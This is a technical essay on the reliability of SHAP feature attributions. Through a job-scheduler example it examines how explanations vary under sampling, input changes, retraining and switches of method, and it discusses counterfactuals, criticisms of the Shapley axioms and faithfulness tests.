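An attribution can be exact for one job and one model and still be sensitive to changes that should matter little. A job's explanation can change when its waiting time is a minute shorter, when the operator retrains the model, or when the analyst replaces SHAP with another attribution method. Each of these changes needs its own test because the causes differ.

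The tests mean little until the sampling error is small. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained one refused loan application twice with the same model, using a new sample of reference cases each time, and the two explanations shared none of their top three features.

### Measuring how far two explanations differ

Suppose an operator trains a job-scoring model twice on the same data, changing only the random seed. Both versions score a certain job 13 points below the reference, but the Shapley values divide those 13 points differently among the features.

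| Feature | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Priority | −8 | −8 |
| GPUs requested | −6 | −3 |
| Waiting time | +4 | +4 |
| Memory requested | −2 | −7 |
| Time of day | −1 | +1 |
| Total | −13 | −13 |

Three measures describe the difference:

- Sign changes: one feature of the five, time of day, changes sign. Its attributions are small, so this matters less than a change from −6 to +6 would.
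- Rank correlation: rank the features by absolute attribution in each version, and let $d_i$ be the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. Spearman's correlation is $1-6\sum d_i^2/\bigl(n(n^2-1)\bigr)$ for $n$ features without ties. GPUs and memory each move two places, which gives 0.6.
- Overlap of the top features: divide the number of features on both lists by the number on either. The top-three lists share priority and waiting time and contain four features between them, so the overlap is 0.5.

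An overlap of 0.5 is close to what chance would produce. These two lists share two features, and two random top-three lists drawn from five features would share 1.8 on average. Hwang and colleagues therefore compare the disagreement they measure with the disagreement between randomised explanations.

They also warn against relying on the Euclidean distance between two sets of attributions. If the two leading features have attributions of 0.10 and 0.09 and swap places, the distance is only 0.014, but the main reason has changed. Rank correlation can also miss this change when there are many features; with 33, swapping the top two lowers it only to 0.9997. If a job owner will see one or two reasons, the analyst should check the top features and their signs.

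### Nearly identical jobs

To test sensitivity to small input changes, the analyst changes the job's features by no more than the accuracy with which the cluster records them, then recomputes the attributions with the same model and reference. The analyst can also compare the attributions of very similar past jobs, which avoids combinations of features that could not occur.

The formula in the two-job example passes this test. If job A had waited 5.1 hours instead of 5, its attributions against job B would have moved from +6 to +6.2 for waiting time and from −17 to −17.1 for priority.

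Models made of decision trees can fail this check because they have thresholds. Suppose a tree adds 10 points if a job has waited at least 5 hours or requests at most 4 GPUs. The reference job has waited 2 hours and requests 8 GPUs, so it gets no points. A job that has waited exactly 5 hours and requests 4 GPUs meets both conditions, so it gets 10 points, and each feature is credited with 5. One minute earlier, the same job had the same score, but waiting time was credited with 0 and the GPU request with all 10.

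Both explanations are correct. The failure shows that the job is close to a threshold, and that the owner should not read the attributions as a general measure of how much waiting helps. The analyst can measure the problem by comparing the largest change in an attribution with the change in the output, which here are 5 points and 0. If the output also jumps, the decision depends on a trivial difference, which is a more serious problem for the operator than an unstable explanation.

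The reference can cause a similar failure. If it consists of all the jobs that started while this one waited, an extra minute of waiting can add a job to it. Running the test once with the reference fixed and once with it updated separates the two causes.

Ghorbani and Zou found in 2019 that small changes to a neural network's input could alter its attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) distinguishes this fragility from the instability caused by retraining.

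### Retrained models

Model multiplicity means that several models perform about equally well but use the features differently. The models that used occupied or free processors were an extreme case, since they agreed in every possible state of the cluster. Similarly, a model can rely on either of two related features, such as GPU and memory requests, and predict almost as well.

To test whether the explanation stays the same, the analyst retrains the model several times with new random seeds, discards any version that predicts clearly worse, and explains the decision about the same job with each remaining version, using the same reference and attribution rule. If a retrained version makes a different decision, the analyst should record that separately, because the two explanations account for different outcomes.

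Changing the random seed does not always change the model, so a test that varies only the seed can miss instability. XGBoost uses no randomness if each tree sees all the rows and columns, and Caraker and colleagues got identical feature rankings from 50 such models. When they trained each model on a different 80 per cent of the rows, 45 pairs of features became unstable, meaning that more than a tenth of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature in the pair ranked higher.

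A failure means that the order of the features is partly an accident of training and that the next routine update may reverse it. This does not make the deployed model's attributions wrong, but version 1's attributions are not enough to conclude that GPU requests matter more than memory requests on this cluster.

The relative effect of retraining and sampling error depends on the data. Caraker and colleagues explained a neural network trained on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They found that 11 per cent of the feature pairs were unstable when they recomputed Kernel SHAP 20 times for one network, and 87 per cent were unstable when they trained 20 networks. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets and sampling caused more on large ones. The breast cancer dataset, with 569 cases, fits that pattern.

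Switching to another type of model can also change the explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, used 24 datasets to compare pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no answers, though their underlying scores could differ. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP attributions was below 0.5.

Thackshanaramana also argues that models of the same type converge on the same attributions as the data grow, which conflicts with the results of Caraker and colleagues. To support this, he ran an experiment that eliminated variation in training and found perfect agreement. Runs that reproduced the same model would agree perfectly anyway, so the result gives little reason to skip the retraining test.

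### How gradient boosting favours the first feature chosen

Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, builds trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that this sequence concentrates credit on one feature in a related group.

Suppose GPU and memory requests predict a job's running time about equally well, and a tiny numerical difference leads the first tree to split on GPU requests. That split accounts for much of what either feature can predict, so both become less useful to later trees. But a single split captures the effect of GPU requests only roughly, and the remaining errors are still slightly more related to GPU requests than to memory requests. Later trees therefore tend to split on GPU requests again, and the model comes to rely on them more. With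 another random seed, the first split could have been on memory requests, and the same process would have favored memory.

The researchers tested this on simulated data with 5,000 cases and 50 features in ten groups of five. They varied the correlation within groups from 0 to 0.95 and repeated each setting 50 times with new data. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the global importance rankings from different runs.

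They compared attributions from single models with two kinds of average over independently trained models. The first used 30 models that differed only in their random seeds. The second used their own procedure, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which trains 200 models with varied settings, drops the less accurate ones and averages the attributions of up to 30 that use the features differently. They also used three real datasets, keeping the data fixed and varying only the training.

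| What they explained | Simulated, correlation 0 | Simulated, correlation 0.9 | Breast cancer | Superconductors | California housing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.376 | 0.840 | 0.969 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | – | 0.721 | – |
| Average over 30 seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.862 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.978 |

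The differences in the simulations are small, and plain averaging over seeds does as well as the elaborate procedure. The breast cancer result is much more striking. Rankings from single models barely resembled one another on those data, which contain 21 pairs of features with correlations above 0.9.

The very large model is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than it looks, because it was the least stable model even when the features were uncorrelated. It also predicted less accurately than DASH, with an error of 0.733 compared with 0.591 at a correlation of 0.9. In a more direct experiment, the researchers varied only the number of trees. Credit became steadily more concentrated as a single sequence of trees grew longer, but not when they averaged independent models with the same total number of trees.

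Averaging only partly restored stability when the simulated outcome included interactions and curved relationships. At a correlation of 0.9, stability rose from 0.811 for the best single model to 0.857 for the average over seeds and 0.887 for DASH, well below the roughly 0.98 that averaging reached in the simpler simulation. The researchers suggest that when models learn different interactions, their explanations differ in ways that averaging does not cancel. Schedulers often contain such interactions, like the one between priority and waiting time in the two-job formula.

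### The attribution impossibility

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint from May 2026 by the same three independent researchers. It argues that better training cannot remove this instability. It mainly concerns global rankings and defines three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature the larger attribution.
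- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good versions of a model disagree about which feature matters more. Suppose one version relies more on GPUs than on memory, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must rank one feature above the other, say GPUs above memory. To be stable, it must keep that order for both versions, which makes it unfaithful to the version that relies more on memory.

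The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that both versions exist. The researchers verified their proofs with Lean 4, software that checks each logical step, but this cannot establish whether the assumption holds for a particular scheduler. They argue that the assumption will hold when two correlated features have interchangeable roles in the data and the training method favours neither. Each order should then appear in half of the models.

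Correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable. In the breast cancer data, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in 2 per cent. A dataset of 32,581 loans had three pairs of correlated features, and none of the pairs was unstable.

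To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about the order of any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable. The share was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among those with 20 or more.

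The paper's introduction states that the most important feature changes in 68 per cent of the datasets, but the survey counted swaps between any two correlated features, including unimportant ones. The paper also calls the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss unstable pairs. But chance can also make the figure too high. A pair that only 5 per cent of models would reverse has a 7.5 per cent chance of counting as unstable. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they were independent, there would be about a 79 per cent chance that at least one would count as unstable. The survey shows that swaps are common in benchmark data, but it does not establish how often they would change the reason a person receives.

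### Averaging over 25 or more models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. The analyst trains at least 25 models, averages their attributions and reports features as tied when the average difference is too small to trust. The number of models needed to rank two features correctly about 95 per cent of the time is roughly

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between their attributions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If the average difference is 1 point and the standard deviation is 3, the analyst needs 25 models. With a standard deviation of 6, the number rises to 98.

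Averaging over 25 models is a starting point, but it doesn't guarantee a stable order. In data on credit card customers in Taiwan, one pair of monthly bills still swapped order 16 per cent of the time. For the most unstable pair in the breast cancer data, averaging reduced the rate only from 45 to 30 per cent. The paper reports no swaps with 50 models, although its formula gives about 120 as the number needed. The experiment had only 50 models in total, so it probably found no swaps because it lacked different averages to compare.

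#### What carries over to a single decision

The paper also claims that attributions for single decisions are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over many cases smooths out variation. Averaging does have this effect, but whether two features swap ranks also depends on the gap between their attributions, and the paper assumes that the gap in a single case is similar to the average gap.

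Suppose one version of a model subtracts 2 points for each unit of GPUs a job requests above the average and 1 point for each unit of memory above the average. Another version subtracts 1 point for GPUs and 2 for memory. For a job that is 2 units above average on both, the attributions to GPUs and memory are −4 and −2 in the first version and −2 and −4 in the second, so the main reason changes. For a job that is 3 units above average on GPUs and 1 on memory, they are −6 and −1 in the first version and −3 and −2 in the second, so GPUs remain the main reason even though the global ranking is unstable. An unstable global ranking is a reason to doubt the explanations of single decisions, but the analyst has to test the disputed job itself, even when the global ranking is stable.

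In a simulation, Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. The main reason given for refusal differed between models for 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants. The data were built to contain this problem, so the percentage does not carry over to real lenders or schedulers.

#### Whose behaviour the average describes

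Averaging versions 1 and 2 of the job-scoring model gives GPUs and memory attributions of −4.5 each. That is a fair summary of what the training procedure tends to produce. But if version 1 is the deployed model, the owner's job was refused a place based on version 1's score, which GPUs lowered by 6 points and memory by 2.

Averaging over more models makes the estimate of the typical order more precise, but it does not make the deployed model any more likely to follow that order. In the example where the average difference was 1 point and the standard deviation was 3, about 37 per cent of individual models would rank the two features in the opposite order, assuming a normal distribution.

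By the linearity axiom, the average of the models' signed attributions equals the attribution of a model that averages their scores, provided the attributions are interventional and use the same reference. An operator who deployed that combined model could therefore use the averaged explanation truthfully for its scores. The equality does not generally hold for a yes-or-no decision or a schedule from an optimiser, because the decision made from an average score may differ from the average of the separate decisions.

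When someone needs to know what a particular model did, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's attributions with a warning about instability, alongside the average. For a disputed scheduling decision, the deployed model's attributions should come first. Comparing them with the retrained models' attributions shows how reliable the order of the reasons is.

### When attribution methods disagree

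Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Two exact methods can give different attributions even for a formula as simple as the one for jobs A and B. One alternative to the Shapley value is to start with job A, replace a single feature's value with job B's, and record how much the score changes.

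| Feature | Shapley value | Replacing one feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waiting time | +6 | +3 |
| Priority | −17 | −20 |
| GPUs | −4 | −4 |
| Total | −15 | −21 |

Waiting time ranks second by the Shapley value but last by the replacement method. This is because the replacement method assigns the full −6 interaction between waiting time and priority to each feature, while the Shapley value splits it between them.

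*GRANITE* (2026) lists the treatment of interactions and the treatment of correlated features as the two main sources of disagreement. To reduce it, the paper divides the cases into regions where interactions and correlations have as little influence as possible. In the two-job scheduler, the ordinary-priority jobs form such a region because their score is waiting time minus GPUs. The two methods give identical results within it.

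Other differences are harder to trace. In case studies on weather and credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) reports that Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME sometimes disagreed on both the direction and size of a feature's effect. It suggests possible causes including interactions between features, sparse data and unstable behaviour near a decision boundary. However, Tree SHAP and Kernel SHAP estimate the same quantity when they use the same output, reference and interventional rule, so a large difference between them in that case points to sampling error or a mistake in the settings.

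For the same reason, agreement between those two is mainly a check on the calculation. Agreement between SHAP and a method built on different assumptions is more informative, though both could still miss something, such as an optimiser that runs after the model.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues in its title that stability depends on both the model and the explanation method. Caraker and colleagues' breast cancer experiments support this. With the same kind of boosted trees, 41 per cent of feature pairs were unstable under Tree SHAP and 91 per cent under permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. An operator who switches methods or model types should therefore repeat the stability tests.

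### A checking routine

The analyst should write down the settings and pass marks before seeing results. For a disputed decision, a suitable pass mark is the same top two reasons, with the same signs, in at least 90 per cent of repeats.

1. Record the model version, target, reference cases, attribution rule and any groups of features. Compute the attributions several times, and increase the sample until the repeats differ by much less than the gaps between the leading features.
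2. Make about 20 slightly altered copies of the job, within recording accuracy, and explain each one with the same reference. If the explanation jumps while the output stays still, look for a threshold and report it.
3. Retrain the model five times, varying the training rows if the seed alone changes nothing. Explain the same job with each version of similar accuracy, and count changes in the decision, the top reasons and their signs.
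4. If the five versions agree and little is at stake, stop. Otherwise train at least 25. If a fifth of all retrained models would give a different main reason, five versions would miss it about 33 per cent of the time, but 25 would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time.
5. If related features trade places, recompute the attributions with those features as one group. In the job-scoring example, GPUs and memory add up to −8 in one version and −10 in the other, which is steadier than either feature alone.
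6. Apply a second method to the same target and reference. Trace any change of sign or main reason to interactions, correlated features or settings, and keep the method chosen at the start unless the check reveals an error.
7. Report the deployed model's attributions with the results of each test, including the failures. Repeat the routine whenever the operator changes the model, its training data or the explanation software.

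## Testing what the attribution shows about the model's reasoning

Job A's explanation could be identical in every repeat without showing its owner how the scheduler reached its decision. Compared with the typical job, A's request for 8 GPUs has an attribution of −6. This is the request's share of the gap between A's score and the typical job's, and it depends on the output, the reference and the method of filling in unknown features. It contains no information about the steps the scheduler took to compute A's score.

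### Two schedulers with identical attributions

Suppose two jobs are waiting for one machine. The first would run for 2 hours and the second for 5. Two schedulers each produce a number, and the first job starts if the number is positive:

- The rule-based scheduler subtracts the first job's running time from the second's, which gives 5 − 2 = 3.
- The planner simulates both orders. If the first job starts, the second waits 2 hours, and if the second starts, the first waits 5 hours. The planner outputs the difference between the two waits, which is also 5 − 2 = 3.

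With two 3-hour jobs as the reference, the output rises from 0 to 3. In both schedulers, the first job's running time has an attribution of +1 and the second's has +2.

The attributions agree because interventional attribution uses only a model's outputs, and these schedulers give the same output for every pair of running times. Sarpong and Commey call this property implementation invariance. It keeps old explanations correct when an operator rewrites a scheduler to run faster, but the operator cannot tell from the attributions whether a scheduler plans ahead, searches through alternatives or follows a simple rule.

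The difference matters when the cluster changes. If the operator adds a second machine and updates the planner's simulation, neither job has to wait and the planner's output drops to 0, while the rule-based scheduler still outputs 3.

An explanation can also omit the quantities a model computes between its inputs and its decision, or credit them instead of the original inputs. Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues studied a reinforcement-learning agent that divides a mobile network's capacity among three kinds of traffic. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses the network measurements before they reach the agent. When the researchers applied SHAP to the agent, the attributions went to the autoencoder's outputs instead of the original measurements, such as the amount of data waiting to be sent.

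Treating the autoencoder and the agent as a single model would give attributions for the measurements but not for the compressed quantities. The researchers also point out that the agent's decisions can depend on its earlier allocations, which makes it unclear what counts as the primary cause of an action.

### What "the reason" can mean

Someone who asks for the reason job A waited may want an answer that an attribution of A's score cannot give.

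| What the person means | Possible answer | Visible in the attribution of A's score? |
|---|---|---|
| An input | "The job had ordinary priority" | Yes, if the reference has a different priority |
| A rival candidate | "Job B scored higher" | No, but a margin between the two jobs includes it |
| A constraint | "Too few GPUs were free" | No, but a target that includes the capacity check can show it |
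| The objective | "The operator wants urgent work done first" | No |
| The training history | "Staff used to favour these jobs, and the model learned from their choices" | No |
| The internal computation | "The scheduler simulated both orders" | No |

Explaining a different target can bring in rivals and constraints, but it cannot show where the scheduler's preferences came from. The 10-point bonus for high priority might have been written into the formula by a designer, learned from past decisions, or learned from a reward. The formula and the attributions would be the same in all three cases. To tell which occurred, an auditor needs the design documents, the reward function or the training records.

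### Why a smaller request would not have started job A

The comparison with the typical job could lead job A's owner to resubmit with a smaller request. The table shows what would have happened if one feature had been different and job B had still scored 12.

| Change to job A | Attribution of that feature | New score | Does A start before B? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 GPU instead of 8 | −6 | 4 | No |
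| High priority instead of ordinary | 0 | 17 | Yes |
| 21 hours waited instead of 5 | +2 | 13 | Yes |

Job A would not have started even with the smallest possible request, but changing its priority would have started it. Priority had an attribution of zero because A was compared with a job of the same priority, and that comparison cannot show what would happen if A's priority were different.

The second and third rows are counterfactual explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, define a "strong" counterfactual as the result of the smallest change that produces a different decision:

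$$\min_{v}\lVert v\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x_0+v)\neq c(x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the case, $v$ is the change and $c$ is the decision. Someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change, such as how many hours of waiting equal one priority level. A strong counterfactual also guarantees that no smaller change would have worked. Most software searches near the original case and returns a case that gets a different decision, without that guarantee. A's owner might learn that the job would have started after a 30-hour wait, when any wait over 20 hours would have been enough.

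Counterfactuals also depend on what stays fixed. The 21-hour example keeps B's score at 12, but if both jobs had kept waiting, B would have gained 3 points an hour and A only 1.

A counterfactual doesn't show what the unchanged features contributed. "High priority would have started your job" is true only because A had already waited 5 hours. If A had waited 2 hours, like B, high priority would have given it a score of 8 and it would still have lost. The attribution of +6 for waiting time, with B as the reference, shows that the wait helped. Someone studying what separated the two jobs therefore needs the attribution, although an owner deciding what to change needs the counterfactual.

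### Whether the Shapley axioms suit explanations

The Shapley axioms are plausible rules for dividing a payment among people who worked together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that they are less suitable for explaining models. It criticizes the linearity axiom, which it calls additivity, noting that the sum of two games has little meaning in itself and that game theorists have described the axiom as "mathematically convenient".

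The paper's example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. If two features have values of 10 and 0.5, the output is 5. When only one feature is known, the other averages zero, and so does the product. Neither feature changes the expected output until the other is known, so each receives an attribution of 2.5. The attributions would be the same if the values were 5 and 1, or 100 and 0.05, so they don't show the relative size of the two values.

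The equal split accurately describes this model, because the whole output comes from the interaction between the features. SHAP interaction values would show this. Linearity is also useful in scheduling, since the margin calculation for jobs A and B relies on it. Dropping the linearity axiom does not necessarily produce better explanations. The paper describes an alternative rule without linearity that would give every contributing feature in a linear model the same share, regardless of the size of its coefficient.

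A second objection is to averaging over all the orders in which features can be added. Research on explanation suggests that people select a few causes and prefer those that were necessary for the outcome. The paper gives the example of a beetle whose long wings require a certain temperature and either of two mutations.

A scheduler could have the same structure. Suppose it holds back a job if the power supply is low and the job needs either many GPUs or a lot of memory. Power is low, and the job needs both. If the reference is a small job at a time of full power, the attributions are 2/3 for the power supply, 1/6 for GPUs and 1/6 for memory. Most people would say the job was held back because power was low, since full power would have let it start, whereas reducing only the GPUs or only the memory would have changed nothing.

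The attributions rank the power supply first, but the owner may see 1/6 for GPUs, cut the GPU request and still have to wait.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Ordinary-priority jobs in the two-job scheduler are one such case. Their features do not interact, so each attribution is exactly the effect of changing that feature from its reference value. The criticism applies more to schedulers whose features interact more strongly.

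### Predicting the model's behaviour from attributions

A positive attribution doesn't necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise the output further. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* gives a counterexample, a model with one feature and the output $2-(x-1)^2$. If $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. A person with $x=1$ receives 2, the highest possible output, and the attribution for $x$ is +2. Knowing that their $x$ is above average, they might try to increase it, but any change would lower the output.

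Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Three schedulers that score jobs only on waiting time illustrate their argument. The job being explained has waited 5 hours, the reference job has waited 2, and the scores follow straight lines between the hours shown.

| Scheduler | 2 hours (reference) | 4 hours | 5 hours (explained job) | 6 hours | Attribution |
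|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | +3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | +3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Schedulers 1 and 2 have the same attribution, but another hour of waiting raises the score in scheduler 1 and lowers it in scheduler 2. Schedulers 1 and 3 behave identically for waits of 4 to 6 hours, yet their attributions are +3 and 0, so the zero does not mean that waiting time has no effect on scheduler 3's score.

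Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of this mistake from an analysis of cancer trials. Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference from the reference and which, in models without interactions, treats each feature on its own. SHAP meets both conditions. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the case, such as rising or falling. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of recognising each behaviour when it is present, for whichever model makes this hardest. Then

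$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The proof requires a family of models that can combine different straight-line pieces, as neural networks can. It also requires some reference cases outside the range where the person wants to predict the model's behaviour.

A particular scheduler could be easier to predict than the worst model in a large family, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. They prove that, under mild conditions on the reference, the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ gives the wrong direction for between 25 and 50 per cent of the models $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution.

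They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image-based. For 20 test cases per dataset, they used feature attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based only on the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

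These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of small changes, but they do not show that the attributions are wrong as comparisons with a reference. In the table above, waiting time accounts for a 3-point difference in schedulers 1 and 2. The theorem also does not apply to linear models, for which attributions reveal the direction of each feature's effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. An analyst can find out with certainty whether a smaller GPU request would have started job A by running the model seven times, once for each request from 1 to 7 GPUs. Job A's scores run from 4 down to −2, so none would have beaten B.

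Testing features that vary continuously takes more queries and requires some limit on how quickly the output can change. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90 per cent sensitivity, whether a 5 per cent change in the features moved the output by more than 1 per cent. That many runs is easy with a fast scoring model, but would take more than two days with an optimiser that takes 10 seconds per run.

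#### What one explanation reveals about other cases

Günther and colleagues examine how much an explanation of one decision narrows down what the model might do on other inputs. They start with all models of a given type that produce the observed output, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less able to fit random data than the starting set.

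By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth, given a large enough sample. The interventional attributions for a case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the explained case. A very deep tree can produce the required outputs for those cases and behave in any way on the rest.

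The paper goes too far for a scheduling dispute when it concludes that single explanations of complex models are "meaningless" unless the developer discloses something about the model, since an owner may care only about one decision. The proof for deep trees assumes continuous features, so that two cases almost never share an exact value. That assumption does not hold on the example cluster, where priority has only two levels and many jobs request the same number of GPUs. The paper also proves that SHAP is informative for models whose output is constant within each cell of a known grid.

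The result is more relevant to an auditor who wants to judge the whole scheduler from a few explained decisions. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the model is, or provide explanations that hold for a region around the case. For example, a scheduler's operator could publish the maximum depth of the model's decision trees.

### Irrelevant features with larger attributions

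Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can be larger for a feature that has no bearing on a prediction than for one that determines it.

Their definition of relevance uses sets of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

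A scheduler with two yes-or-no features is enough to produce the problem. It gives the following scores:

| | Long job | Short job |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reservation | −2 | 2 |
| Reservation | 1 | 1 |

The explained job is short and has a reservation. Any job with a reservation scores 1, whatever its length. If the reference contains all four combinations of length and reservation status in equal numbers, the average score is 0.5. The expected score is 1 given only that the job has a reservation, and 1.5 given only that it is short.

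The reservation therefore adds 0.5 if it becomes known first and subtracts 0.5 if it becomes known second, so its attribution is 0. Short length adds 1 if it becomes known first and nothing if it becomes known second, so its attribution is +0.5. Short length gets all the credit, even though the reservation alone determined the score.

Later papers extended the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest absolute attribution. Both papers prove that such models exist, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common they are.

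The main reply is that relevance and attribution answer different questions. Relevance concerns what guarantees the output, while attribution concerns how the output differs from those of the reference cases. Separating the four comparisons shows where the zero comes from:

| Reference job | Reservation | Short length |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reservation, long | +1 | +2 |
| No reservation, short | −1 | 0 |
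| Reservation, long | 0 | 0 |
| Reservation, short | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | +0.5 |

The reservation helped the job relative to a long job without one, and hurt it relative to a short job without one. A reader who looked at the individual comparisons would therefore not conclude that the reservation made no difference. But this does not fully answer the objection, because the irrelevant feature still has the larger attribution in the first row.

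#### Repaired scores

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concluded that Shapley values for explainability were "fundamentally flawed". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the problem more narrowly to the coalition value and keep Shapley's formula.

*The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) explains the idea behind the repair, which is that a feature deserves credit when adding it to a set of known features makes the set sufficient for the prediction. One way to do this is to set the coalition value to 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, the reservation then scores 1 and the job's length scores 0. An irrelevant feature always scores 0, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

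Suppose the target is whether job A scores at least 12, and no job on the cluster ever waits longer than 10 hours. An ordinary-priority job can then score at most 9, with a 10-hour wait and a request for 1 GPU. Ordinary priority alone guarantees that A loses to B, so priority gets an attribution of 1 and the other features get 0. This agrees with the counterfactual, since only a change of priority could have started A.

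The repaired scores also have weaknesses. If the cluster sets no limit on waiting, an ordinary-priority job could eventually score 12, so priority alone no longer guarantees the outcome. Priority and the 5-hour wait together still guarantee it, so each now scores 1/2, which halves the credit given to priority because of a case that may never occur in practice.

They also lose the signs and units of ordinary attributions. Only all three features together guarantee A's exact score of −3, so each gets 1/3. The owner could not tell from these equal values that the long wait helped and the GPU request hurt. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues let the analyst treat scores within a chosen tolerance as equal, but the result then depends on that tolerance.

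The repaired scores are therefore better for finding which features determined a yes-or-no decision, while ordinary attributions are better for dividing up a difference between two scores.

### Faithfulness tests

Theoretical criticisms show how attribution can fail for some models. An operator also needs to know whether the explanations match the behaviour of the scheduler in use, and several tests are meant to measure this.

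Masking tests, such as the one Chen and colleagues ran on loan applicants, replace the features with the largest attributions first and record how far the output moves. If the explanation is faithful, the output should move quickly, but the result depends on the replacement values. Replacing job A's priority with job B's raises the score by 20 points, while replacing it with the typical job's leaves the score unchanged.

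Masking can also create impossible jobs. Retraining the model without the masked features avoids this, but it tests a different model. For example, the retrained model could switch from relying on data about occupied processors to data about free ones, which would hide the original model's dependence on the occupied-processor data.

Perturbation tests check whether the attributions predict how the output responds when features change. The analyst changes some of the features, adds up their attributions and compares the sum with the actual change in output. The table shows this test for job A, using B's values as the replacements, and compares Shapley values with the simpler method of replacing one feature at a time.

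| Features changed to B's values | Actual change in A's score | Predicted by Shapley values | Predicted by single replacements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Priority | +20 | +17 | +20 |
| Waiting time | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| GPUs | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Priority and waiting time | +11 | +11 | +17 |
| Priority and GPUs | +24 | +21 | +24 |
| Waiting time and GPUs | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| All three | +15 | +15 | +21 |

If the test changes only one feature at a time, single replacements predict perfectly, while the Shapley values have a mean squared error of 6. If it includes all seven changes, the Shapley values have an error of 5.1 and single replacements have an error of 10.3. The scheduler and both explanations are the same in each test, so which explanation predicts better depends entirely on which changes the analyst includes. Sarpong and Commey report that published evaluations on the same benchmarks have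 also reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

The remaining approach is to add a rule whose effect is known in advance. An analyst could copy the scheduler and make the copy subtract 5 points from the score of every job submitted by one project. For those jobs, the interventional attribution for the project should fall by exactly 5 when the reference job comes from another project. Any other result indicates a mistake in the software or its settings.

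Planted rules work less well as tests when features interact. We know the two-job formula completely, but that doesn't tell us whether Shapley values or single replacements treat its interaction correctly. If the rule is planted in the training data, the model also may not learn it, and a correct attribution would then look like a failure.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model without being useful. Günther and colleagues point out that an explanation that repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but gives the reader no new information. An analyst should therefore choose a test that resembles the intended use. If owners will use the explanation to decide what to change, the test should use changes they can make.

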